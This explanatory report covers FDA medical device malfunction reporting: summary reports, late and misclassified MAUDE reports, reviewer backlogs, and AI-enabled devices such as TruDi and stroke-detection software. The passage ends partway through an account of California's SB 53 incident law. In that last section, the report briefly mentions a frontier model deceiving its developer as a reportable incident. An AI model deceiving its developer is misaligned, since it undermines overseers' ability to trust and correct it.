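Under the newer program, a company files one record for each combination of brand, model and type of problem. The record's first sentence must state how many malfunctions it covers. The company then describes what happened and what its investigation found, much as it would for a single event.

Suppose a company learns between January and March that the screens of 400 patient monitors of the same eligible model have gone blank. It can send the FDA one record by April 30. If it learns in May that one of those failures seriously injured a patient, it must file a separate injury report within 30 days and reduce the count in the original record to 399.

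The FDA estimates that submitting a report takes about six minutes, whether it covers one event or many. At that rate, a summary of 400 events takes six minutes, while 400 individual reports take 40 hours. One commenter thought the estimate was very low, and it excludes the work of investigating each complaint, which the company still has to do.

Researchers can no longer count malfunctions by counting records. In the pilot, summaries cut the number of reports by more than 87 percent, so each record stood for more than seven events on average. MAUDE's downloadable files include the number of events in each summary, so users can add them up. Anyone who counts records instead will treat the 400 blank screens as a single failure and underestimate how many events MAUDE's annual totals represent.

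### Does the newer program work?

The FDA argues that summaries save reviewers from spending their limited time rereading descriptions of familiar faults. Shuren argued in 2019 that the newer program frees staff to focus on deaths, serious injuries and other high risks. Grouping similar events may also make trends easier to spot. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Comments on FDA’s Reclassification of Surgical Staplers* condemned the old program's secrecy but accepted that the program may have been created for the legitimate purpose of reducing paperwork.

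Michael Carome of the advocacy group Public Citizen argued in 2018 that by grouping malfunctions, companies could "obscure — either intentionally or unintentionally" important details of individual ones, MedTech Dive reported. This could make it harder for the FDA and the public to find the root cause of a malfunction. If a company describes 400 blank screens as one problem, an outsider may never learn that 30 of them happened just after a software update.

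The FDA replied that companies must provide about as much narrative detail as in an individual report. It also rejected industry requests to combine events across whole product families or shorten the descriptions to high-level summaries. These limits are sensible, but the company still decides which events are alike and what to say about them, so Carome's objection has merit.

Little evidence shows which side is right. The pilot showed that summaries reduced the number of reports and that both large and small firms could prepare them. The FDA concluded that the summaries preserved the essential information, but the results it described do not show whether reviewers would find a dangerous fault as quickly as before. No independent evaluation of the program appears to exist as of 2026. A useful one could compare how long the FDA took to notice faults that later led to recalls when it received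 individual reports and when it received summaries.

The program has changed only modestly since 2018, though the FDA has made more product codes eligible. In 2023, industry groups asked the agency to clarify which products qualify (Al-Faruque, 2023, *Industry asks FDA to clarify voluntary malfunction reporting program requirements*). The final guidance that the FDA issued in August 2024 was almost identical to the earlier draft apart from some sample reports (Al-Faruque, 2024, *FDA finalizes malfunction reporting requirement guidance for lower-risk devices to ease burdens*).

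### Condensing, delay and secrecy

The alternative program condensed reports, delayed them and hid them from the public. A regulator can choose each of these separately, as the FDA's later changes show.

| Type of report | Form | When it is due | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual malfunction report | One record with a narrative for each event | Within 30 days | The report, with confidential details removed |
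| Alternative summary before 2017 | One row of codes for each event | Every quarter, half-year or year | Nothing until the 2019 release |
| Alternative summary from 2017 | One row of codes for each event, plus a companion report | Every quarter | The companion report, with the total number of events |
| Voluntary malfunction summary since 2018 | One record with a narrative for each group of similar events | Every quarter | The summary, with confidential details removed |

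Secrecy is the hardest of the three to defend. Summary spreadsheets save reviewers the same amount of time whether or not they are public. The events that the FDA described as well known were known mainly to the agency and the manufacturers. Shuren said the product labeling often mentioned them. A surgeon might learn from the labeling that a stapler can jam, but not that the FDA was receiving 800 reports a month.

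Condensing reports is useful, but the best format depends on what the reader needs. The old spreadsheets had no narrative, but they kept a separate row for each event with the date the company learned of it. The newer summaries explain the problem better but merge the events, so a reader can't see whether 400 failures were spread over three months or all came in one week. Companies could add a list of dates to each summary with little extra work, since they already have to keep a file on every event.

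The delay in the newer program is 30 to 122 days, depending on when in the quarter the company learns of the malfunction. This probably does little harm for a fault the FDA already understands. The delay is riskier when a familiar fault suddenly becomes more common, because the first-of-its-kind condition no longer applies and the FDA may not learn of the increase until the next quarterly deadline. A company that recognizes an urgent danger must still report it within five days, but that again depends on the company's judgment. Individual reports would arrive sooner only if companies met the 30-day deadline, and BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) describes research on manufacturers that missed it.

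## Studies of missing, late and misfiled reports

A malfunction report can warn the FDA only if somebody notices the failure and tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer files the report on time and in the right category, and somebody at the agency reads it. Researchers and government auditors have found large losses at most of these steps, though failures that nobody notices are almost impossible to count. Each loss needs its own remedy. Fining manufacturers for late reports, for example, doesn't get a nurse to report a faulty pump instead of just replacing it.

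### Hospital problems that never reached the FDA

In December 1986, GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FDA had never heard about 99 percent of the device problems GAO found in hospitals. GAO had asked a nationally representative sample of community hospitals for the most significant problems with each of ten devices during 1984, and hospital staff described nearly 1,200 problems.

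Only 9 percent of these problems had injured anyone, but 37 percent could have caused serious injury or death. So at least 28 percent were dangerous failures that had hurt nobody, the kind the malfunction rule is meant to catch.

Hospitals told no one outside about roughly half of the problems, and they were no more likely to report those that had injured a patient. When they did report a problem, they usually told the manufacturer or a distributor, and 83 percent of the time they did so orally. More than half of the health professionals surveyed did not know that the FDA had a voluntary reporting program. Hospitals dealt with most of the problems themselves, often by repairing or replacing a part, but a hospital that fixes its own ventilator can't tell whether ventilators elsewhere have the same fault.

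The 99 percent figure describes the period before December 1984, when the FDA's rule took effect and manufacturers had to start reporting, so it can serve only as a baseline for judging the rule. GAO expected the rule to help only slightly, because manufacturers cannot report problems that hospitals never tell them about.

The FDA received about 18,000 reports a year in the first three years after the rule took effect, up from 2,500, according to GAO's February 1989 report. Even then, a third of the device firms that the FDA inspected had not heard of the rule, so firms that failed to report were not always concealing problems. Manufacturers sent an average of more than 70,600 reports a year in fiscal years 1991 to 1994. FDA officials attributed the growth to better compliance and to a large number of reports about silicone breast implants.

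Hospital reporting has changed much less. The Congressional Budget Office predicted that the 1990 law would bring in about 40,000 more reports a year, but GAO's 1997 review found that hospitals and other user facilities had sent only about 3,200 a year. Over the same four years, manufacturers reported 5,976 deaths to the FDA and user facilities reported 978. The rules explain some of that gap, because manufacturers at the time had to pass on every report from a health professional, even if they knew their device was not to blame. But in a 1993 survey in three states, only 46 percent of facilities knew about the reporting requirements.

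In 2007, user facilities sent 3,234 reports, 2 percent of the total, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (2026) pools surveys of health professionals and estimates that 45 percent had encountered an adverse event involving a device, but only 17 percent had ever reported one. The surveys' results varied widely, so these averages are rough. Nobody knows how much of the 99 percent loss remains, particularly for malfunctions, which hospitals are still not required to report.

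### Late reports, 2019 to 2022

The best evidence on lateness comes from Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*. They studied 4,432,548 initial reports that the FDA received from 3,028 manufacturers between September 1, 2019, and December 31, 2022. About 65 percent of the reports concerned malfunctions. For each report, they compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

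| Time from the company learning of the event to the FDA receiving the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports, or 13.5 percent, were certainly late by the companies' own dates. BMJ Group's press release gave a figure of more than 1.2 million, but that includes reports with unusable dates, some of which may have been on time. The true share of late reports is therefore between 13.5 and 29 percent. Two-thirds of the reports known to be late took more than six months, which is hard to explain as narrowly missing a deadline.

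Some of the invalid dates implied that the FDA had received a report before the company knew about the event. This may be because, under an FDA practice that ProPublica described, companies replaced the date they first learned of an event when they updated a report. If so, the FDA is partly to blame for the missing information.

Reports of deaths were late about half as often as reports of malfunctions:

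| Type of report | All reports | Known to be late | Share known to be late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Serious injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

Companies may recognize more quickly that a death is reportable. But the difference between injuries and malfunctions is small, so this study gives little support to the idea that companies report late only when a failure is harmless. Device class made a larger difference. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4 percent of those on class III devices were late, compared with 6.9 percent for class I. The longest delays in learning about failures may therefore involve some of the devices patients depend on most.

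Three manufacturers filed more than half of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (BD) with 25.2 percent, Medtronic with 19.5 percent and Dentsply with 10.1 percent (Schneider 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). BD's share is about 150,000 reports, many more than the 25,000 late pump reports that were already public. These shares don't show how often each company was late, since a company that sells more devices will tend to have more late reports. The other 3,025 manufacturers filed about 270,000 late reports between them.

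Companies often sent their late reports in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for roughly 42,000 of the late reports, or 7 percent. Its manufacturer had been steadily filing other reports on time, then filed all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. Alexander Everhart, the study's lead author, told Schneider that the FDA "can't really stop it until after it happens."

Batches like this one may have a partly innocent explanation. A malfunction that leads to a recall becomes reportable under the FDA's fifth criterion, so a company that had honestly judged hundreds of complaints too minor to report might then have to report them all. But in that case the original judgment was probably wrong, and the reports still came too late to give any warning.

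Everhart and colleagues could not tell why companies were late or whether the delays hurt anyone. They noted that a company might be hiding information or might need time to verify an event. The rule doesn't allow extra time for verification. The researchers also relied on companies to give honest dates, and they could count only late reports that eventually arrived. A company that had still not reported 10,000 complaints at the end of 2022 would therefore look better than one that had just reported them.

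The paper suggested that the FDA use the penalties it already has, or that it or an outside group regularly publish the names of the companies and devices with the most late reports. Publishing names would be cheap, and it is more promising because late reports are concentrated in a few firms. But a list that counts only late filings could discourage a company from filing its backlog of old reports.

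### Deaths filed under other categories

The person filing a report decides whether to call the event a death, an injury or a malfunction. That choice can determine whether the FDA reviews the report, because the agency routinely reviews every report filed as a death but not every report of an injury or malfunction.

Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, looked for deaths that had not been classified as deaths. They ran a language-processing program over MAUDE reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020, searching for terms such as "patient expired." It flagged 290,141 reports. About 151,000 were already classified as deaths, and about 139,000 were classified as injuries, malfunctions or something else, or not classified at all. Because a word like "death" can appear in a report on a patient who survived,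 the researchers read a random sample of 1,000 reports from outside the death category, along with selected others.

The patient had died in an estimated 23 percent of the flagged reports outside the death category, or about 31,552 reports. Another 151,000 reports were correctly filed as deaths, so about 17 percent of all reports of patients who died were in the wrong category.

According to ICIJ, the FDA objected that words like "death" do not automatically make an event a death report. This would answer a simple keyword search, but the researchers had also read reports themselves. A better objection is that patients can die for reasons unrelated to the device. FDA guidance on the database reserves the death category for events in which the reporter believes the device was, or may have been, a factor. If a patient's glucose meter fails and the patient later dies in an unrelated car crash,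 "malfunction" is the right label. But Lalani and colleagues point out that companies must use the death category when they do not know the cause of death. Some of the 31,552 reports were probably filed correctly, but the estimate cannot show how many.

The finding also makes malfunction reports a less reliable count of harmless failures, since some describe patients who died. Researchers can now check the labels on a much larger scale. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (2026) describes a system that assigned categories from the text of each report without seeing the manufacturer's choices. It also recoded the device problems, which companies classify using 487 codes that two people may reasonably apply differently. Even a system that made no errors could not find a death that the company left out of its description.

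### Reports that nobody read

In October 2009, the inspector general of HHS, the FDA's parent department, published a review of how the FDA had handled device reports from 2003 to 2007. The auditors examined databases and files on regulatory actions, and interviewed FDA analysts and senior officials. The annual number of reports doubled over that period, from 72,866 to 150,210. The auditors concluded that the FDA's device center did not systematically use the reports to find and deal with safety problems.

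According to *The MDR Reporting System Badly Needs Reform* (Shapiro, 2010), the center assigned only 10 percent of malfunction reports to an analyst. Analysts read fewer than a third of these within 30 days and fewer than half within 60, so they read at most about 3 in 100 of all malfunction reports within a month of arrival.

The volume of reports explains some of this, but not the slow handling of the most urgent ones. Manufacturers sent only 54 five-day reports in 2007, and FDA analysts read just 6 percent of them within five days. Manufacturers also filed 31 percent of those reports late, down from 64 percent in 2003, according to HealthLeaders Media's *FDA Review of Adverse Events Caused By Medical Devices Is Inadequate* (2009). When analysts noticed that a manufacturer was repeatedly late, they usually just called the company.

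Many reports contained too little information to be much help, even if analysts read them promptly. The Institute of Medicine noted that half of the manufacturers' reports in 2007 lacked details identifying the device, such as its model number, and 11 percent did not describe what had happened. An analyst cannot connect failures of the same pump model if the reports don't identify the model.

The review may have missed some of the FDA's responses to reports, because analysts had documented little of their work. The auditors also did not verify the reports or estimate how many were missing, according to Health Imaging's *OIG asserts FDA's CDRH is not efficient*. Their figures are almost twenty years old and do not measure the FDA's performance in 2026. But the problems did outlast the review, since the inspector general still listed its recommendations as not fully carried out in December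 2012, as Gaffney (2012) reported in *Government Report Details FDA's Progress, Failures in Implementing Improvements*.

Shapiro, a lawyer, went further and called for an end to malfunction reporting. Companies spent heavily on deciding which malfunctions were likely enough to cause harm, and FDA inspectors spent time checking those decisions, yet most of the reports went unread. Shapiro argued that a smaller set of reports, limited to deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, would be easier for the agency to review and a more reliable guide to real problems. In Shapiro's view, anyone who wanted to keep malfunction reports should have to prove that the FDA could use them.

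This is a strong argument against collecting reports and ignoring them, but a weaker one that malfunction reports contain nothing useful, because an agency that assigns a tenth of them to analysts has hardly tested whether they do. Later evidence suggests that the FDA does use device reports. According to a study covered by MedTech Dive, they were the first source of concern behind almost half of the safety communications the agency issued about devices from 2011 to 2019. That figure combines malfunctions with injuries and deaths, so it doesn't directly answer Shapiro's challenge.

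Ending the requirement to report malfunctions could also make misfiled deaths harder to find. A company that now files a doubtful death as a malfunction leaves a record that researchers can discover. Without the requirement, it might file nothing.

### Why nobody knows the true number

Nobody can multiply these studies' percentages together to work out how many reportable malfunctions occur, because the studies cover different decades, devices and kinds of event. Some failures also go unnoticed, since a patient may leave the hospital before a problem appears and then see another doctor who never connects it with the device. Even a complete list of failures would not settle the number, because companies may disagree about whether a failure is dangerous enough to report.

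Other errors push the count up, because several people may report the same event. *Thermal products dominate FDA adverse-event reports for electrophysical agents* (2026) cautions that linked records can describe a single account. The FDA has also moved many events in and out of public view through its reporting exemptions. The public count could therefore be too high for one device and far too low for another.

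Failure rates are harder still, because the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = devices in use × failures per device × share of failures reported

The public database gives only the number of reports. Suppose 100,000 of one company's pumps are in use and 1 in 100 has a reportable malfunction each year. If the company learns of and reports half of these malfunctions, the FDA gets 500 reports. A competitor has 10,000 pumps in use, of which 1 in 20 has a reportable malfunction each year, and it reports only a fifth of them, so the FDA gets 100 reports. The competitor's pump is five times as likely to malfunction even though it has a fifth as many reports.

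Comparing each company with its own past doesn't solve the problem, because reports can rise when a device is getting worse, when more people are using it, or when the company has hired someone who takes complaints seriously. The Philips recall showed how quickly the share of problems reported can change. Judging companies by raw counts can even penalize honest ones, since a company that trains its staff to recognize malfunctions will appear to have more of them.

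The reports are still useful despite these problems. One detailed account of a key that registers a single press twice may be enough to prompt an engineer to inspect the keypad, but the engineer would need other data to find out how common the fault is.

### What active surveillance could find

Device reporting is passive surveillance, in which the regulator waits for manufacturers and hospitals to send information. In active surveillance, the regulator searches for it in sources such as insurance claims and electronic health records. If those records identified the exact device model each patient received, researchers could count the patients with each model and compare their later illnesses with those of similar patients who had a different one.

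Active surveillance would supply the missing number of users, and it would not depend on a nurse suspecting the device or a company deciding to report it. It would be most useful for problems that look like ordinary illness. No single doctor can tell whether a patient's cancer came from a breathing machine, but comparing thousands of patients, as the Canadian and French studies of Philips users did, might show a difference. Everhart and colleagues included active surveillance among their proposals, and an editorial published with their paper called it essential.

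The main practical obstacle has been identifying the device. A Medicare claim might show that a patient had received a pacemaker, but not which one. According to Mondaq's summary, the inspector general found in 2017 that the lack of this information on claim forms made it harder for the FDA and the Medicare agency to spot poorly performing devices early.

Better records would still miss many harmless failures. If a pump's key sticks and a nurse switches to another pump in time, the patient has no new diagnosis and the hospital has no extra treatment to bill for, so the infusion looks normal in the claims data. The same is true of a ventilator that shuts down for ten seconds while someone is standing beside it. Active surveillance might pick up a failure that led to an early replacement operation, but it generally works by finding harm, so it misses much the same failures as a harm trigger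 does.

In 2002 the FDA started MedSun, a network that grew to about 350 hospitals and other facilities with staff trained to recognize and report device problems, including ones that hurt nobody. The Institute of Medicine found that 252 MedSun facilities reported an adverse event in 2007, compared with 267 of the thousands of facilities outside the network. Facilities that joined may have been more conscientious to begin with, so training may not explain the whole difference. GAO had recommended in 1986 that the FDA explore a similar approach, in which a representative sample of hospitals would voluntarily report problems to manufacturers. Such a sample could give the FDA a better idea of how many dangerous failures it was missing, though it would not catch them all.

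## AI-enabled medical devices under the malfunction rule

The FDA's reporting system developed around hardware, and a nurse can usually tell that a ventilator has stopped. Devices that use machine learning, in which software works out its own rules from example data, can fail less visibly. A program that estimates the chance that a scan shows a tumor will sometimes be wrong even when it works as designed. The FDA had authorized more than 1,350 AI-enabled devices by January 2026, according to *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026). The malfunction rule applies to these devices as it does to any other, and companies do file reports, but the reports capture broken parts much better than bad predictions.

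### Broken parts, users' mistakes and wrong answers

One research team classified 266 reports from January 2015 to October 2021 on devices it had confirmed to use machine learning. In 66 percent of them, nobody had been hurt but the problem could have caused harm in other circumstances. Another 4 percent described near misses, such as a user who noticed that the software had calculated an overdose of insulin. Only 16 percent described actual harm. A rule that required reporting only after someone was harmed would therefore have missed at least 70 percent of these reports.

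Only 25 of the 266 reports, or 9 percent, were mainly about an algorithm's wrong result. The team traced 82 percent of the events to the data going into the device. In most of those cases the machine had captured no data at all, often because a part had broken, overheated or moved unexpectedly. One model of mammography device accounted for 184 of the reports, so the study offers more evidence about faults in X-ray machines than about faults in AI.

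There were 248 device faults and 18 problems with how people used the devices. The use problems were about four times as likely to harm a patient (10 of 18, compared with 33 of 248). In one case, a home heart monitor reported a normal heart rhythm to a person who was having a heart attack, and who then delayed getting help. The monitor cannot detect heart attacks, as stated on its label. The manufacturer attributed such events to user error.

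The reporting rule may explain part of that fourfold difference, because it lets companies leave out harmless events caused solely by user error. Use problems therefore look rarer and more dangerous in the database than they are.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger set. The FDA had authorized about 950 AI devices by August 2024, and the paper's final dataset links 823 of them, cleared from 2010 to 2023, to 943 reports. Companies classified 91 percent of these reports as malfunctions, compared with 77 percent of reports on devices without AI.

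Two types of product, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, account for 63 percent of the reports. Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent, and Price repeats a similar figure. This is inconsistent with their own table, in which the five most-reported product types make up only 87 percent. The reports are still highly concentrated, but Babic and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because a few manufacturers are unusually careful about reporting.

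These reports may not all concern AI. The study of the 266 reports excluded blood glucose meters because their clearance documents contained no sign of machine learning. The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices but says it isn't comprehensive.

As with other devices, the number of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous a device is. Many of the glucose monitor's 231 malfunction reports involved user error, such as using an expired test strip. A system for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports. Neither involved serious harm, but in both the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

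### Too little detail to find an AI fault

An AI device may work well in one hospital and badly in another, so an investigator needs to know where the device was used, who used it and when. Babic and colleagues found that reports on AI devices left out this information even more often than reports on devices in general.

| Missing information | AI-enabled devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
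| Type of place where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Occupation of the person reporting | 30% | 13% |

Jessica Handley and colleagues examined whether such reports could reveal safety problems with AI in a 2024 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. They found that the reports lacked detailed data specific to algorithms, according to Price. In a 2026 investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Reuters identified at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them, or 8 percent, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Some of the others presumably involved an AI error that the person reporting did not recognize, but nobody can tell how many.

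The categories are unreliable too. Babic and colleagues found two reports classified as deaths, and the text of both suggested that the device had nothing to do with the death. They also question an injury report about software that analyzes blood flow in the heart. The software's result had wrongly reassured a patient who later needed urgent care, and the company blamed an analyst's mistake. That report was probably classified correctly, though, because the rule covers serious injuries that user error contributed to. The category describes what happened to the patient and is not a finding about the algorithm.

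Many faults may never produce a report that anyone can find. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices authorized up to August 2024, of which companies had recalled 43. For 29 of the recalled devices, they found no matching report in MAUDE. For 22 of these, they also found no safety notice from European regulators. They may have missed some reports because they searched by manufacturer and device name. A company can also discover a fault in its own testing before any customer does.

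### TruDi: more reports after the AI arrived

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, near the brain and major arteries. Acclarent, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that then sold the system, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. According to Reuters, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the device's roughly three years on the market before that. From then until late 2025, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, or about 25 a year, up from about three.

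The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people. In most cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments inside the patient's head. Spinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas, claiming that the AI had contributed to their injuries. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it. Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI had caused any injury. Reuters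 could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

The sharp increase doesn't establish that the AI made TruDi more dangerous. Surgeons may have used the system much more after 2021, and Reuters doesn't give the number of operations. Several reports can describe the same event. A 2023 recall and the two lawsuits may also have prompted people to report problems that would otherwise have gone unreported. The two strokes aren't independent evidence about the device because, according to the lawsuits, the same surgeon performed both operations.

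The AI may not be the part that failed. Acclarent said its machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon selects. Most of the alleged errors were in locating the instrument, which is a different task. But a software update that adds one feature can also break others.

The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) provides firmer evidence of a software fault. Acclarent began the recall in September 2023 because the screen could show the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The FDA attributed the fault to a "software design change" and listed spinal fluid leaks and damage to the base of the skull among the possible consequences. The recall covered 141 systems running particular software versions with particular curettes, and the record does not mention AI. The recall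 confirms that TruDi's software could mislead a surgeon, but this fault can't explain all the reports.

To find out whether the AI was responsible, investigators would need to know which software version each surgeon was using, whether the AI feature was on, what the system's logs recorded, and how many operations used each version. A rule that required reports only of harm would have brought in the injury reports but probably not most of the other reports, so the malfunction rule gave outsiders more information.

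### When is a wrong prediction a malfunction?

The position that TruDi displays is either accurate or not, at least in principle, but it is harder to say when a prediction has failed. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80 percent chance that a patient has a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device has not necessarily malfunctioned, because it also gave that result a 20 percent chance. If it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 are ill, when about 80 should be, the device is clearly miscalibrated. No report on a single patient would reveal this.

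Devices that give a yes-or-no answer raise the same problem. Suppose a program that looks for strokes in brain scans has a label saying it detects 90 percent of them. When it misses one, the manufacturer can argue that it met its specifications, since the label allows for one miss in ten. The patient's doctor can reply that the program was supposed to find the stroke and didn't. Part 803 defines a malfunction as a failure to meet specifications or to "otherwise perform as intended," so both arguments have a basis in the rule.

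Neither answer works well. If every miss is a malfunction, the manufacturer has to presume that it will happen again, and a missed stroke can easily cause serious injury. With 100,000 strokes a year, the manufacturer would have to report 10,000 misses even though the program was performing as labeled. If misses within the stated rate don't count, the manufacturer reports none of them. It could also keep reporting none after the detection rate fell to 80 percent, because each missed stroke would look just like the earlier ones.

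A single hospital is unlikely to notice that decline. If it scans 20 stroke patients, it should expect the program to miss two strokes at the old rate and four at the new one. But a program that still detected 90 percent of strokes would miss four or more out of 20 about 13 percent of the time, so four misses could easily be bad luck. If ten such hospitals pooled their results and found 40 misses in 200 strokes, the probability that a program still working at the old rate would miss that many would be below 1 in 1,000. The hospitals would first have to find out which patients had really had a stroke, and somebody would then have to collect the results.

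Treating errors within the stated rate as normal would also partly revive the abandoned 1984 exemption for malfunctions disclosed on the label. A company could then gain much the same exemption by stating a high error rate on its label.

Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted implantable heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. None of the reports mentioned an injury. Medtronic's product literature warns that the AI can misclassify real abnormalities. The company told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 cases and that the device had missed only one abnormal event. It attributed some of the others to data display problems, and told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some. Medtronic would not fully explain each case, so outsiders can't check its conclusion.

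### Drift, and averages that hide a group of patients

An AI device can also get worse without any change to the device itself. The mix of patients may shift (covariate shift), or the relationship between patients' characteristics and their illnesses may change (concept drift). Price recounts that programs for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, became much less accurate when COVID-19 reached hospitals in 2020. In one group of hospitals, sepsis alerts more than doubled in the weeks after the first COVID patients arrived. The software could not reliably distinguish the new disease from the bacterial infections it had been trained to recognize.

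Poor performance in one group of patients can be just as hard to see. Suppose the stroke program scans 1,000 stroke patients, of whom 100 belong to a minority that was scarce in its training data:

| Patients | Strokes | Detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 840 | 93% |
| Minority | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The program meets its 90 percent claim exactly, but it misses four in ten strokes among patients in the minority group. A doctor who sees one of those misses has no reason to connect it with the patient's background.

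Problems like these may never be reported. Babic and colleagues give the example of a tool for sorting emergency patients that doctors find useless. The doctors will probably ignore it, and few people think of uselessness as something to report to the manufacturer.

Babic and colleagues write that there is currently no way to report concept drift to the FDA, which seems slightly too strong. If a company's own analysis shows that its program now detects 80 percent of strokes instead of the 90 percent on the label, the program no longer meets its specifications, and the company has to consider whether to report a malfunction.

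The larger difficulty is that the reporting rule doesn't require the company to do the analysis. If the label contains no claim about a particular group, the company can also argue that poor results in that group don't breach any specification. Labels and public summaries often include little information about how a device performs in different groups. Price cites a review of 903 devices in which fewer than a third had results reported separately for men and women, and fewer than a quarter had results reported by age.

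### Proposals for regular measurement

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report to the FDA every quarter any significant update to their training data and any substantial change in the conditions in which the device is used. Manufacturers would also report on performance, including results for different groups and checks that similar patients get similar answers. Labels would name the populations used to train and test the device. These requirements would help with drift and uneven performance because companies would have to look for problems instead of waiting for complaints.

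Their suggestion of an independent investigation before companies file reports of deaths and serious injuries is less convincing. It might produce more accurate reports, but they would arrive later. Investigating after filing would avoid the delay.

In September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use, including how to detect drift. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) stated that the agency was not proposing a policy change. The request drew more than 100 comments, according to Healthcare Dive.

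In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to add fields to its reports for algorithmic stability and for differences between the training data and the patients a device serves. It complained that the reporting tool "simply has categories for malfunctions, injury or death." That overlooks the codes for specific problems, which already cover software and incorrect output. But those codes describe what went wrong in a single event, so they don't capture a gradual change in the patient population. New fields would help only if companies also had to fill them in on a schedule. The association did suggest that manufacturers monitor their devices according to risk, from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance. It wanted to exempt administrative tools and software that only supports a clinician's decision.

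Manufacturers largely opposed new requirements. AdvaMed, a trade association, argued that the FDA should rely on its existing quality rules, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Those rules already require companies to monitor feedback, handle complaints and correct faulty products. Olympus said that manufacturers already collect device logs and other data from real use. AdvaMed also said that no single monitoring approach would suit every AI device, which is a fair point, since the category includes both sinus surgery systems and heart monitors.

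A complaint system catches only the problems that people report, which is the weakness of the industry's position. Even a "locked" model, which does not change by itself, can become less accurate when its patients change, as the sepsis programs did. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association nonetheless suggested that locked models may not need monitoring after they go on sale. If companies already hold the logs, as Olympus says, checking them for drift should cost less than the industry implies, though companies can't tell from the logs alone whether a diagnosis was right.

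Patient advocates asked for openness about how devices perform. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a nonprofit, told the FDA that when an AI device goes wrong, patients may experience it as extra visits, extra tests or confusion about why their care has changed. Few of these effects would count as a serious injury, so an error could burden thousands of people without requiring an injury report.

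The debate has since moved to generative AI. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices, whose topics include monitoring after sale. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Medical providers again want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

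One idea in the discussion paper is to assess a device by how independently it acts and how much a wrong output would matter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supported this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asked for refinements. It also warned that poorly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The malfunction rule already takes into account how much harm a failure could do, but not how independently the device acts, even though a wrong answer is more dangerous when no clinician checks it.

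If the FDA collects more data, it will also need more people to review it. Reuters reported that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025. Their work included testing whether a device's performance deteriorated over time. The FDA's parent department says the agency is still recruiting AI specialists.

Hospitals may end up doing some of the work. The safety nonprofit ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use, and says it will work with the FDA, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urged hospitals that buy these devices to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a device offline.

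## California's AI incident law compared with the device rule

Most AI systems are not medical devices, so their developers have no duty to tell the FDA when the systems malfunction. For the most powerful general-purpose models, the closest US counterpart to the malfunction rule is SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The law mostly covers failures that caused harm. Developers must report a failure that hurt no one only if a model deceived its developer and several other conditions are met.

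### What developers must report

SB 53 covers frontier models, which are broadly capable AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, any of these events is a critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
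2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
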